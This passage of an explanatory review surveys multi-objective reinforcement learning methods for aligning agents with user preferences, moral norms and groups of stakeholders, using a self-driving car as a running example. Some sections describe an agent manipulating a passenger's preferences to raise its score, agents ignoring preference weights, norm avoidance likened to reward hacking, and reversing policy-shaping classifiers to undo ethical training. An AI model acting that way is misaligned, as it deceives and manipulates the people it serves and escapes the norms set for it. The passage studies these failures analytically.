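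Chaput and colleagues ran the simulation for 10,000 steps, with one of them acting as the user. The user had to define a context 42 times, mostly near the beginning. The number of future dilemmas not covered by any context dropped sharply within the first 50 steps.

Forty-two questions in 10,000 steps is encouraging, but each one takes considerable effort. The agent observes 11 quantities, so each context has 22 bounds. The method's designers can probably set these sensibly, but an ordinary resident might not be able to. The researchers say they still need to test the method with several non-expert users.

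The number of questions is also a poor measure of whether the agent reused the answers correctly. Wide bounds mean fewer questions but cover more situations in which the user might have chosen differently. For instance, a resident might turn up the heating on a cold evening because a frail relative is visiting. The agent can't observe the visit, so it would do the same on every similar evening.

Users can also choose only among the actions the agent has found. When Chaput and colleagues tried 20 random weightings of the learned actions, every resulting policy scored only about 0.2 out of 1 for environmental sustainability. A resident who cared mainly about the environment would have had little to choose from.

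Still, the method lets users choose between concrete actions instead of abstract weights, and they have to choose only when there is a real trade-off. How often that happens depends on the minimum levels, and a user who sets them all to zero will never see a dilemma.

### Checking that the agent obeys

Knowing the user's weights helps only if the agent acts on them. A network that takes the weights as an input may still ignore them. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) show that the usual performance measures can give good scores to agents that ignore the weights.

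One such measure, expected utility, is calculated from the best result an agent can produce for each set of weights. A car that can drive gently or briskly could mix up the two and speed over bumps whenever the passenger asks for comfort. It would still get a perfect score, because a gentle drive is among the results it can produce.

The researchers instead measure controllability, which is how well a change in preferences produces the intended change in behaviour. For each objective, they calculate the rank correlation between its weight and the agent's result on it. A correlation of 1 means a higher weight always goes with a better result, and a negative correlation means a higher weight tends to go with a worse result.

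Researchers trained one type of agent that takes weights as an input and two types that do not, in versions of three computer games, including MOBA, a team battle game. For each game and type, they trained 30 agents and tested the best one. They gave the agent that takes weights 30 different sets of them.

| Game | Correlation between each objective's weight and result |
|---|---|
| Tetris | Combos 0.87, drops 0.73, rotations 0.70 |
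| Snake | Food −0.16, corpses −0.66, death 0.96 |
| MOBA | Death 0.52, experience 0.74, towers 0.06 |

The Tetris agent followed its weights fairly well. In Snake, raising the weight on corpses worsened the result on that objective, which the researchers think may be due to a badly designed reward. In MOBA, the weight on towers had almost no effect. In both Snake and MOBA, an agent that ignored preferences had a higher expected utility than the one that used them.

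A high correlation doesn't guarantee useful control, because it reflects only the order of the results. A car that became very slightly smoother each time the passenger raised the weight on comfort could score 1. A perfectly obedient agent can also score below 1. The best policy for the delivery truck switches only once as client 1's weight rises, so its correlation over 30 evenly spaced weights would be about 0.87. The measure is most useful as a warning sign, and a negative correlation on a safety objective would be a serious warning.

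### When preferences change

So far we have assumed that the user's preferences stay the same while the agent learns them, but an emergency or a new passenger can change them at any time.

If the agent has already learned a set of policies, such as a convex coverage set for linear weights, it can switch to another policy when the user's preferences change. A network that takes the preference weights as an input can also adapt, without storing separate policies. In one Tetris game, de las Heras Molins and colleagues moved all the weight to rotating pieces halfway through, and the agent soon began to rotate them much more often.

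The car also has to notice when the passenger's preferences change. Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose in *Adaptive Alignment* that an agent use the user's reactions to do this. The agent starts with a policy that suits the average user or this user's last known preferences. After acting, it monitors signals such as facial expressions and sounds, estimates which objectives it got wrong and selects a different policy. It could also move gradually to neighbouring policies, which would make its behaviour look steadier but would take longer to adapt to a large change.

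Learning from users' reactions would spare them from answering questions, but Harland and colleagues present no experiments, and reactions are hard to interpret. A passenger may wince because of a speed bump or a bad email. One formula they suggest adjusts each objective according to how far its reward fell short of an ideal. On a slow drive with one sharp bump, an agent using this formula could attribute a cry of pain mainly to the slow speed.

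Harland and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent can correct itself only after doing something the user dislikes, and that correcting the policy may not make up for the harm. They suggest that the agent may also need to explain its actions and repair the harm. Correcting mistakes after they happen is reasonable when the agent sets the temperature in a car, but not when it decides how close to drive to cyclists.

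### Transferring what the agent has learned

Non-linear preferences make switching harder, because there may be infinitely many policies worth storing. Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that receives one non-linear utility function after another. The agent doesn't know which will come next, and it has only a single network of fixed size.

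The method adjusts the strength of the network's connections to suit the current utility function. It divides the space of possible outcomes into a grid, calculates the average utility in each cell and multiplies the strength of a different connection by each average. Any remaining connections keep their full strength.

Suppose the two objectives are deliveries to the truck's two clients, each rescaled from 0 to 1, and the grid is three cells by three. One cell covers outcomes where deliveries to client 1 are in the top third of the range and deliveries to client 2 are in the bottom third. If utility is the minimum of the two, the average utility in this cell is 0.17, so its connection works at 17% strength. If utility is an equally weighted sum, the average is 0.5. Similar utility functions produce similar networks, so the agent can reuse what it learned for one function for a similar one.

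The number of cells grows quickly with the number of objectives. A layer with 4,096 connections has room for 64 divisions per objective with two objectives, but only four with six. With four divisions, a utility that jumps from 0 to 1 when an objective reaches 62.5% and one that rises steadily from 0 to 1 between 50% and 75% produce the same mask, because they have the same average in every cell.

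Deschamps and colleagues added their method to an existing ESR algorithm and compared the result with the original algorithm. In three of the four test environments, they also tried two established techniques for learning a series of tasks. One protects connections that were important for earlier tasks, and the other switches off a different part of the network for each task. The table gives the utility at the end of training, averaged over a large set of randomly generated utility functions.

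| Environment | Objectives | Plain | Protected connections | Switched-off parts | Soft masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep sea treasure | 2 | 0.420 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.460 |
| Four rooms | 3 | 0.514 | 0.584 | 0.638 | 0.768 |
| Minecart | 3 | 0.832 | 0.781 | 0.839 | 0.871 |
| Fruit tree | 6 | 0.269 | 0.380 | 0.265 | 0.270 |

Soft masking helped a lot in the four rooms environment and a little in two others. In the fruit tree environment, every agent got stuck on a policy it had found for the first utility function. Protecting connections gave the best result there, but Deschamps and colleagues think this was mainly because it happened to help the agent explore.

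The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the masking itself, because the mask also gives the network a description of the current utility function, which the plain agent's network doesn't receive. The researchers argue that giving the network the whole grid as an ordinary input would make the input too large, but they don't report testing this, which would have been feasible with two objectives and a coarse grid.

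A random generator produced all the utility functions, and the agent always received the current one directly. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a survey of learning agents that keep adapting, also points out that the utility comes from outside. In an emergency, the car could use soft masking only after someone or something had worked out the passenger's new utility function. MORAL could help find it, but it would do so by asking the passenger more questions when they are least able to answer.

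### Do choices show what people want?

Demonstrations, answers and facial expressions are behaviour, which can differ from what people want. Deschamps and colleagues warn that this gap may limit user satisfaction as algorithms improve. Better learning doesn't close it, because an agent that perfectly predicts a passenger's choices also reproduces their mistakes.

Some mistakes are easy to deal with. If passengers tend to choose the first option they see, the agent can randomize the order so that the mistakes mostly cancel out. MORAL's tests with random answers are relevant to this kind of error, but not to consistent errors, such as choosing the fast, bumpy road every morning and regretting it every evening. Asking more questions in the morning would only make the agent more confident in the wrong weights.

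The car could ask the passenger again in the evening and compare the answers. If they differ, someone has to decide which to follow, and the passenger's behaviour alone can't determine that. The passenger could decide in advance, for example by telling the car to ignore requests for speed on days when their back hurts.

Gathering more evidence about users can also intrude on their privacy. Chaput and colleagues consider a system that learns people's moral profiles from questionnaires and everyday behaviour, but ask whether anyone wants a machine that observes their every move to infer their values.

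### Preferences that the agent helps to shape

An agent can also change the preferences it is supposed to serve. At the speed bump, the car can get a utility of at most 1 with the bad-back weights, but 2.76 with the late-for-the-train weights. If its goal is to maximise utility under whatever weights the passenger has at the time, it would do better with a passenger who is always in a hurry. It might learn to make the passenger feel rushed by displaying the seconds lost at every bump. The car would pursue the higher number even though the two utilities come from different functions, so the increase doesn't mean that the passenger is better off.

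One reply is to have the car judge everything by the passenger's original weights. Accelerating then has a utility of 0, so the car gains nothing by making the passenger impatient. However, the car has an incentive to stop the passenger from changing their mind, even when the passenger has good reasons to, because a hurried passenger would make it accelerate.

An agent's incentive to influence the user's preference weights depends on how the agent learns. Designers of agents that take weights as an input typically draw new weights at random for each training episode. Nothing the agent does affects which weights come next, so training never rewards it for influencing them. The same is true of the random sequence of utility functions in the soft-masking experiments.

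This protection disappears if the car keeps learning from real passengers and is rewarded for their pleased reactions over many trips. One version of Harland and colleagues' proposal does use reactions as a reward, but only to choose the next adjustment. A company could produce the same effect unintentionally by testing several versions of the car and keeping the one with the most satisfied passengers, since that version may have satisfied them by changing what they wanted.

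A system can't always avoid influencing its user, and the influence isn't always bad. Harland and colleagues note that users adapt their behaviour as they come to understand a system. Chaput and colleagues want users to learn from the dilemmas they see and perhaps reconsider their preferences. A resident who discovers that cheap heating leaves the neighbours short of power may decide to use less.

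The difference seems to be in how the change happens. The resident learned something true and could have ignored it, whereas the car made its passenger impatient because doing so raised its score. Asking people afterwards whether they approve of the change is an unreliable test, because the passenger who has become impatient may well say yes.

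## Making moral norms hold whatever the user prefers

A passenger who is late for a train may want to pass a school at 50 km/h where the limit is 30. If obeying the limit is one objective in a weighted sum, a strong enough preference for speed can outweigh it. To prevent this, the designer can make the penalty so large that speeding never scores higher than obeying the limit, or handle the limit separately from the sum.

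### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the car can follow three policies. Each has two expected returns, one for the passenger's goal and one for ethics, where breaking the speed limit counts as negative.

| Policy | Own goal | Ethics | Total, ethical weight 0 | Total, ethical weight 2 | Total, ethical weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −2 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 9 | −0.5 | 9 | 8 | 6.5 |
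| C | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With an ethical weight of 2, the agent no longer picks the worst policy, but it picks B, which mildly violates the norm. The car still breaks the speed limit whenever the passenger gains enough. The agent prefers C to B only when the weight exceeds 4, because choosing B instead of C gains the passenger 2 points and loses 0.5 on ethics, and 2 / 0.5 = 4.

Preventing milder violations requires a larger weight. If B broke the limit on only one drive in a thousand, its ethical return would be −0.001 and the weight would have to exceed 2,000. A designer can't guess this weight without knowing which policies are available.

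### Calculating the weight

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, present a way to calculate it, called ethical embedding. They start from a single moral value, such as civility, and give it a normative and an evaluative part. The normative part lists norms that prohibit, permit or oblige actions. The evaluative part grades actions from −1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy). They include grades because a list of obligations would miss good actions that go beyond duty, such as acts of charity.

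At each step, the agent receives

ethical reward = praise − number of norms violated

total reward = own reward + w × ethical reward

An action's praise equals its grade if the grade is positive, and 0 otherwise. A blameworthy action that no norm prohibits therefore receives no penalty. By their definition, an ethical policy never violates a norm and collects as much praise as possible. The agent should follow the ethical policy that best serves its own goal.

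To find w, the method first computes the policies that are best for some positive weights. It then takes the two with the highest ethical returns and solves for the weight at which the top one overtakes the other. In the example, C overtakes B at a weight of 4. The method can ignore A because C overtakes it at 1.5.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues test this in a small game. An agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. A norm prohibits hitting the other agent, and using the bin earns a praise value of 1.

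| Policy | Own goal | Ethics | Best when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | Below 5.2 |
| Only avoids hitting anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | Between 5.2 and 7 |
| Always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | Above 7 |

With a weight of 7.1, an agent trained with Q-learning learned to use the bin. It gave up most of its own return, partly because a discount factor of 0.7 reduces the value of a reward by 30% for each step of delay.

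The last part of this loss does not improve compliance, since the agent in the second row never hits anyone either. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe some praiseworthy actions as good but not obligatory, yet a sufficient weight makes the agent perform them whatever the delay. A passenger might accept that the car must not hurt people but object if it stops to clear litter on the way to the station. The agent also has a reason to look for occasions to earn praise, so a car praised for letting pedestrians cross might choose roads with more crossings. A designer who only wants the norm to hold can leave the praise out.

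### What the theorem assumes

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that if a finite problem has an ethical policy, some finite weight on the ethical objective makes every optimal policy ethical. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a maximum the agent could gain for its own goal by acting unethically and a minimum it could lose on ethics. Any weight above the ratio of that maximum gain to that minimum loss is enough.

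A finite weight can make the norms hold because the designer sets it after calculating every risk that the agent could take. If a smaller risk appears later, the weight may no longer be enough, since, as noted earlier, an agent with any finite penalty will accept a small enough risk of injury.

The assumption that an ethical policy exists is a strong one, because a single policy has to break no norms and also earn the most praise. Suppose that a car can earn praise twice by speeding once to take two injured people to hospital. Its ethical return is 2 − 1 = 1, while a law-abiding drive that arrives too late to help gets 0. No ethical policy exists, so the theorem doesn't apply, and a large ethical weight would make the car break the norm against speeding, though that may be the right decision.

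The method also excludes norms that contradict each other. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues follow Stuart Russell's argument that in a true moral dilemma there are good arguments for every option, so a machine that decides wrongly does no more harm than a person would. But many conflicts between norms are not true dilemmas. If a car can give a cyclist enough room only by crossing a solid line, most drivers know which rule to break. The ethical reward subtracts 1 for either violation, so the car's choice would depend on how much of a hurry the passenger is in.

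Finally, in the theorem, the agent's own goal is fixed, but users differ and change their minds. If a passenger is in such a hurry that the own-goal returns of A, B and C double to 20, 18 and 14, the required ethical weight rises from 4 to 8. With a weight of 5, B scores 15.5 and C scores 14, so the car speeds again. For the norm to hold whatever the user prefers, the designer has to limit the user's weights, for instance by making them add up to 1, and choose an ethical weight high enough for every combination the user can set. The user must also be unable to change the ethical weight.

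### Several values, and a car that avoids pedestrians

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extends ethical embedding to several ranked values. The ethical policy is the best one under the strict ranking described earlier. That ranking includes the agent's own goal as the value of achievement.

No single set of weights can reproduce such a ranking in every problem, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that for any finite problem, some positive weights yield the right policy. They find the smallest such weights by linear programming, a standard technique for optimising a weighted sum under linear constraints.

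In one example, an agent chooses between four actions with rewards of (5, 4, −1), (1, −2, 8), (4, 3, 8) and (5, 3, 2). The third value matters most, then the first, then the second, so the third action is best. Weights of (10, 1, 100) make the agent choose it, but so do weights of (3, 1, 4).

The main test is a car on a small grid with two pedestrians, who move partly at random. The car gets 14 points of achievement for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach it. Hitting a pedestrian costs 10 points of safety, and driving over a bumpy area costs 10 points of comfort. Safety ranks above comfort, and comfort above achievement. The method found 14 candidate policies. The ethical policy hits no pedestrians or bumps and scores 6 for achievement, while the policy that maximises achievement alone scores 10. An ordinary Q-learning agent then learned the ethical policy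 from the weighted reward.

The weights were 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, though the paper is inconsistent about the order of comfort and safety, so the last two may be swapped. Either way, the agent loses at most 7.5 points in total for hitting a pedestrian and 1 point for each step of delay. If roadworks made the safe route eight steps longer, an agent that kept learning with these weights would score higher by hitting the pedestrian, at least if rewards aren't discounted. If comfort does have the higher weight, the agent would also prefer hitting a pedestrian to driving over a bump.

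Neither situation occurs on the original map, so this doesn't contradict the theorem, but it does show how little margin the smallest sufficient weights leave. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for small weights because they assume that the designer gives something up by rewarding ethical behaviour. A designer who cares about safety should choose much larger weights.

In this test, one policy satisfies both safety and comfort, so the two never conflict. The 2026 journal article that followed, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, reports that the car's ethical behaviour changes with the order of the values.

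The 2023 paper also measures how long the calculation takes as the number of values grows. It uses an artificial grid with one dimension for each value, so every extra value also multiplies the number of states. The table gives the times for a grid with seven cells in each dimension.

| Values | States | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
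| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Going from four values to seven multiplies the number of states by 343 and the time by about 3,000. With more than seven values, almost all grids took over ten hours. Nearly all of the time is spent finding the candidate policies. If people later change the order of the values, the method can reuse those policies and finish the remaining steps in a fraction of a second.

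A real car has far more states than these grids, and the calculation also requires the probability of every transition. A designer who knew all this could install the ethical policy directly, because the method finds that policy before calculating the weights. The weights are useful mainly when the agent will learn for itself.

### Keeping the norm out of the sum

Other methods don't need a large enough weight, because they never add the norm to the user's goal. One is lexicographic learning, which ranks ethics above the user's goal, like the earlier thresholded rules but without the thresholds. The agent learns separate estimates for ethics and the user's goal, and uses the user's goal only to choose between actions that tie on ethics. In the earlier example, it would choose C even if the passenger's returns doubled.

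Learned estimates almost never tie exactly. If two actions are equally ethical but noise makes their estimates differ by 0.001, a strict learner will choose between them by that difference and ignore the user's preferences. Treating estimates within a small tolerance as ties solves this, but it also allows small violations, which can add up over a long drive.

A shield works on actions instead of estimates. It checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks any that are forbidden, so the passenger's weights have no effect on it. However, a shield has to look ahead. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h, so blocking acceleration when a child is ten metres away is too late. The shield must limit the car's speed before then, which requires a model of how cars and children move. If the model is wrong, the shield may allow a dangerous action.

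Shields are better suited to prohibitions than to duties that take many steps to fulfil. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) uses different components for the two. In its example, a robot delivering packages across a narrow bridge might push people into the river, where they will drown unless it rescues them. A shield can stop the robot from pushing people, but the robot has to learn how to carry out a rescue.

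A separate reasoning module decides which obligations apply. It contains rules such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them" and an order of priority in case the robot can't obey them all. The robot learns these rules from a moral judge, which could be a group of people with a stake in the system. If the robot ignores someone who is drowning, the judge tells it that it had a reason to help, and the robot adds the rule. In the prototype, the judge is a program.

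This gives the robot explicit reasons that people can examine. But a robot that learns from corrections has to fail before it learns the rule, so at least the early training should happen in simulation. A fixed priority can also be too crude. Dargasz suggests that a robot that puts rescue first is arguably reasoning soundly when it pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person. Many deontologists would disagree, and the robot would have put a second person in danger of drowning.

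In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) write norms in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The reward represents only the agent's task. A norm might require that the agent have at least a 0.5 probability of reaching its goal without falling into a pit. The algorithm improves the policy step by step while ensuring that it satisfies the norm.

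One example is a care robot that has to remind someone to take their medication, help them shower and make breakfast. A reward for speed encourages it to do these in whatever order is quickest. But people expect breakfast to follow the shower on most days, and medication to follow breakfast except on fasting days. The robot should also let the person linger over coffee. Such rules are easier to write in a logical language than to reproduce by finding the right reward values.

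Makarova and Abbas prove that their algorithm converges, but only to a local optimum. The agent will satisfy the formula, though another policy that also satisfies it might serve the user much better. The formula also needs a probability threshold, which they note engineers often derive from the failure rates of a system's parts. A threshold of 0.99 still permits a violation in one run out of a hundred.

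In his doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) gives several stakeholders a say in which norms apply. He builds on AJAR, the argumentation framework mentioned earlier, and on Jiminy, a system that considers arguments from stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement. Advisors supervise a learning agent and decide by argumentation whether each norm applies in the current situation. For example, one norm in his taxi simulation forbids stopping on the road, but a pedestrian in front of the taxi could be an argument for an exception.

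Writing all the exceptions by hand would take a lot of work, so Alcaraz also presents an algorithm that extracts the arguments from data. But if the user is one of the stakeholders, their preferences can again influence what counts as a norm. Someone has to decide which arguments a passenger can make against the speed limit, and should probably exclude being late.

| Method | Who supplies the norms | What it guarantees | When norms conflict |
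|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical embedding | The designer | Optimal policies are ethical, if an ethical policy exists | Conflicts within a value are excluded; a ranking settles conflicts between values |
| Lexicographic learning | The designer | Depends on the algorithm and the tolerance | The higher-ranked objective wins |
| Shield | The designer | The agent takes no blocked action | There may be no permitted action left |
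| Deontic constraint (Makarova and Abbas) | The designer, as a logical formula | The policy satisfies the formula and is locally optimal for the task | Outside the method so far |
| Reason-based agent (Dargasz) | A moral judge, case by case | The modules should enforce whatever obligations the agent infers | A learned order of priority decides |
| Normative pipeline (Alcaraz) | Several stakeholders | Nothing formal yet; Alcaraz lists this as future work | The advisors argue it out |

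The methods in the table with the clearest guarantees help least when norms conflict, because a guarantee needs a fixed standard and a conflict puts that standard in question. A constraint or a shield is the better choice for a speed limit outside a school, which rarely conflicts with another rule. Proving that the robot on the bridge complies is of little use until someone has decided what it should do.

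### Steering an agent that has already learned

All these methods require the designer to build the norm into the agent or its training. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, instead correct an already trained agent while it acts. They use MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games in which players often score points by lying, stealing or killing. Labels on each choice record 13 types of ethical violation and attempts to gain power.

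Mujtaba and colleagues selected ten games and trained an agent on each to score as many points as possible. They also trained a classifier for each trait, such as killing or deception, using other games from the benchmark. When the agent has to choose, the classifier's predictions for each action give a second set of probabilities, and the final policy is a mixture:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_classifier(a)

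With α = 0, the original agent decides alone, and with α = 1, only the classifier does.

They compared this "policy shaping" with several baselines. One agent chose at random. Another had an "artificial conscience", which penalised harmful actions during training. A third was a language model prompted to behave morally, and an "oracle" used the true labels to avoid violations. The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and violations relative to the random agent, which is set at 100.

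| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Policy shaping, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Policy shaping, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Language model, moral prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 77 | 108 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82 | 30 | 34 |

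(The shaped agents and the oracle target one trait at a time, and their figures for all violations are averages over those agents.)

Policy shaping reduces the trait it targets. At full strength, killing drops from 162 to 50. But the agent then scores no more points than one that plays at random, because its training no longer affects its choices.

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the artificial conscience in ethical behaviour. That is true for most individual traits at full strength, but the overall trade-off looks worse. At α = 0.5, the shaped agents committed about 6% fewer total violations than the agent with an artificial conscience but scored just over half as many points. The main advantage of policy shaping is that the agent doesn't need to be retrained. The language model, LLaMA 2 7B, is small and dates from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about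 current models.

False alarms probably account for some of the lost points. The classifiers detect about 90% of the actions that have the relevant trait, but these actions are rare. Based on the reported scores, only about one in nine of the actions flagged as killing actually involves killing. The fairness classifier is wrong about a third of the time.

Policy shaping also can't guarantee that a norm will hold. Suppose the original agent would kill 90% of the time, and the classifier assigns that action a probability of 5%. With α = 0.5, the agent still kills 47.5% of the time, and even with α = 1 it does so 5% of the time. A shield would remove the action, but it would also block every action flagged by mistake.

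Avoiding one kind of violation can make others more common. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm correlated negatively with deception and spying. They suggest that lying is often the milder alternative to violence in the games. An agent that avoids killing may therefore lie more, which may be an improvement unless honesty was the norm that mattered.

Anyone who controls the classifiers can also reverse their effect. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the artificial-conscience agents towards violations, with α = 0.8, killing rose from 102 to 163 and deception from 98 to 162, matching or exceeding the levels of agents with no ethical training. The researchers present this reversal as useful when the original alignment was mistaken, but a user with access to these settings could also undo the ethical training in minutes, without retraining. If a norm is to hold whatever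 the user prefers, the user must not be able to change α or the direction of steering.

### Guarantees about rewards and about streets

Sceptics can object that even a perfect guarantee about the reward doesn't guarantee that the car will behave ethically on the road. Suppose the council lowers the limit outside the school from 50 to 30 km/h, but the car's map still has the old limit. The car gets no penalty for driving at 50 km/h, so its policy counts as ethical under the theorem even though it is breaking the law. A shield or a logical formula that uses the same map would fail in the same way.

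The guarantee also concerns the policy the agent should end up with. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues point out that the agent remains free to violate norms and is penalized for doing so while it learns. This is acceptable in a simulation, but the car then learns to obey the norms of the simulated street, which may differ from the real one.

An agent can also get around a norm without violating it. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well that its designer didn't intend. Suppose the speed limit has an exception for medical emergencies. The exception is reasonable because a passenger having a heart attack and one who is late for a train may both put a high weight on speed, so the weights alone can't distinguish them. But a car that gets more reward for arriving early might learn to keep asking whether there is an emergency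 until the passenger says yes. It could then speed with no violation on record. Every exception that designers add creates another opportunity for norm avoidance.

The guarantees are still useful despite these objections. If a car with a proven weight speeds past a school, the proof lets investigators rule out the possibility that the passenger's hurry outweighed the penalty. They can then concentrate on the map, the sensors, the simulation and the training, each of which engineers can test separately.

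The designer can also combine methods that fail for different reasons. A large enough ethical weight makes the car plan a route on which it doesn't need to speed, while a shield that reads road signs with a camera could catch the error in the map. If both relied on the map, the shield would add little.

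## Serving many people whose values differ

Norms protect other people by ruling some actions out, but a car can make people's lives worse without breaking any norm. If it takes a quiet street to save its passenger two minutes, the residents have to hear the noise, which the passenger's utility function leaves out. Some systems, such as traffic lights, also serve hundreds of people at once, so no single user's weights can determine what they should do.

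### Ethics among several parties

Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) argue in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* that ethics always involves several parties, because it combines one party's concern for another with a notion of justice. They criticise AI ethics for mostly studying single agents in hypothetical dilemmas, and would rather study the whole sociotechnical system, meaning the people and organisations involved, the software agents that act for them, and the devices and data the agents use.

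One example is a phone that decides how loudly to ring. The caller, the person being called, people nearby and a library that needs silence are all stakeholders, because the volume affects them. A principal is a stakeholder who can also act within the system. When a hospital transfers a patient, the doctor and the nurse are principals but the patient usually isn't, even though the patient has the most at stake. A child near the road is also a stakeholder but not a principal, since the child has no agent and no weights to set.

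Murukannaiah and colleagues call an agent's way of responding to other people's value preferences its ethical posture. A whole system can also have a posture, such as a utilitarian one that maximises total welfare or an egalitarian one that minimises the differences in how well it satisfies people. An agent therefore has to consider the values and postures of its user and the other people it affects, as well as the system's posture. Murukannaiah and colleagues suggest that the agent could accumulate a kind of guilt whenever it goes against someone's preferences, which would discourage it from doing so again.

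The paper sets out a research agenda and has no experiments. Its definition leaves out duties to oneself, which some philosophers recognise, but it fits the car well. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) adds a practical reason for studying several agents together. Even a perfectly ethical agent would have to work with others that have different ethical preferences, or none. For example, a car that always gives way might never get out of a side road once other cars have learned that it will wait.

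Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have applied ethical embedding to several learning agents in the ethical gathering game. The agents gather apples to survive, but some gather faster than others. Agents with plenty can pass apples on through a shared donation box. To embed the moral value of beneficence, the designer adds a reward for donating surplus apples, and the agents learn to make up for the inequality between them.

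When several agents learn together, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. A guarantee therefore has to describe an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. The agents learn to donate because they are rewarded for it, and the designer decides what the slower gatherers need, whereas in most real systems someone first has to find out what the different people want.

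### Finding the groups in a society

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn this from comparisons. They assume that people nearly agree on what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them. Their model of a society has three parts:

- one shared grounding, in the form of a reward vector with a component for each value
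- a small number of clusters, with each person assigned to one
- one set of linear weights for each cluster

Each person compares each pair of trajectories once for each value and once overall. A firefighter might say that the first rescue was more professional, the second saved lives more directly, and the second was better overall. The method learns the grounding from the answers about single values and the weights from the overall answers. It alternates between assigning each person to the cluster that fits them best and adjusting the grounding and weights to fit the answers.

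Meanwhile, an agent learns a policy for each cluster, and people answer questions about the trajectories it produces. Their answers matter because a reward that fits the original comparisons can still mislead the agent when it does things nobody has compared.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the firefighting simulation and on the grid with a car and two pedestrians. The firefighting society had 15 simulated people with five value systems, and the car society had 28 people with 14 value systems. They compared the method with an earlier clustering method that learns only from fixed data, and with PbMORL, which uses answers to questions posed during training but doesn't look for clusters. They ran each method ten times.

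| Simulation | Method | Overall preferences matched | Judgements about single values matched | Largest utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | Earlier clustering | 91.5% | 86% | 46.7 |
| Firefighters | PbMORL | 92.2% | 86–92% | 1.24 |
| Firefighters | New method | 96.8% | 95–97% | 0.17 |
| Car | Earlier clustering | 77.1% | 63–78% | 18.6 |
| Car | PbMORL | 89.0% | 65–88% | 1.78 |
| Car | New method | 90.8% | 75–89% | 1.52 |

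(The last column shows how far the clusters' policies fall short of the best known policies, for the weights where the gap is largest.)

The earlier method matched over 90% of the firefighters' preferences, but its policies were useless, which shows why the questions during training matter. The new method did best on every measure in the table, though its lead over PbMORL in the car simulation was small. It also requires less from people, because they only have to answer according to their own values, whereas PbMORL may require comparisons under any set of weights.

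The figures for matched preferences are averages, which can hide a badly served minority. If the model matched 97% of the preferences of 25 people and only 33% of the preferences of the other three, the average would still be about 90%. The simulations can't show whether this happens to small groups, because every value system had the same number of people. In the car simulation, the method sorted 14 value systems into four to six clusters, so some people had to share weights with others who wanted something different. The method also favors clearly distinct clusters, even if they fit slightly worse.

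The simulated people also agreed on the grounding by design, so the tests don't cover values that people understand differently, such as fairness. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that future work let groundings differ between people.

### Voting at a traffic light

Separate policies for separate clusters are useful when each person has their own car, but not when everyone has to share one decision. *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) studies a simulated junction where two one-way roads cross and a learning agent controls the traffic lights.

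The first agent, trained to minimise the number of stops as a rough measure of emissions, learned never to change the lights. Cars on one road never had to stop, while cars on the other stopped once and waited forever. An agent trained to minimise waiting changed the lights constantly, which caused many stops.

Korecki and colleagues keep both networks and let the drivers vote. Every five seconds, each driver approaching the junction votes for fewer stops or for less waiting. The vote concerns the whole junction, so a driver can't ask for a shorter wait for themselves alone. Under majority voting, the agent follows only the winning network. Under proportional voting, each network's weight is its share of the vote, and the score of an action is

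score = share for stops × stops score + share for waiting × waiting score

Suppose that 60% of drivers want fewer stops and 40% want less waiting. The stops network gives nearly equal scores to keeping the lights as they are (0.55) and changing them (0.45), while the waiting network scores changing them much higher (0.9 against 0.1). Under majority voting, the lights stay the same. Under proportional voting, keeping them scores 0.37 and changing them scores 0.63, so the lights change because the minority has the stronger preference.

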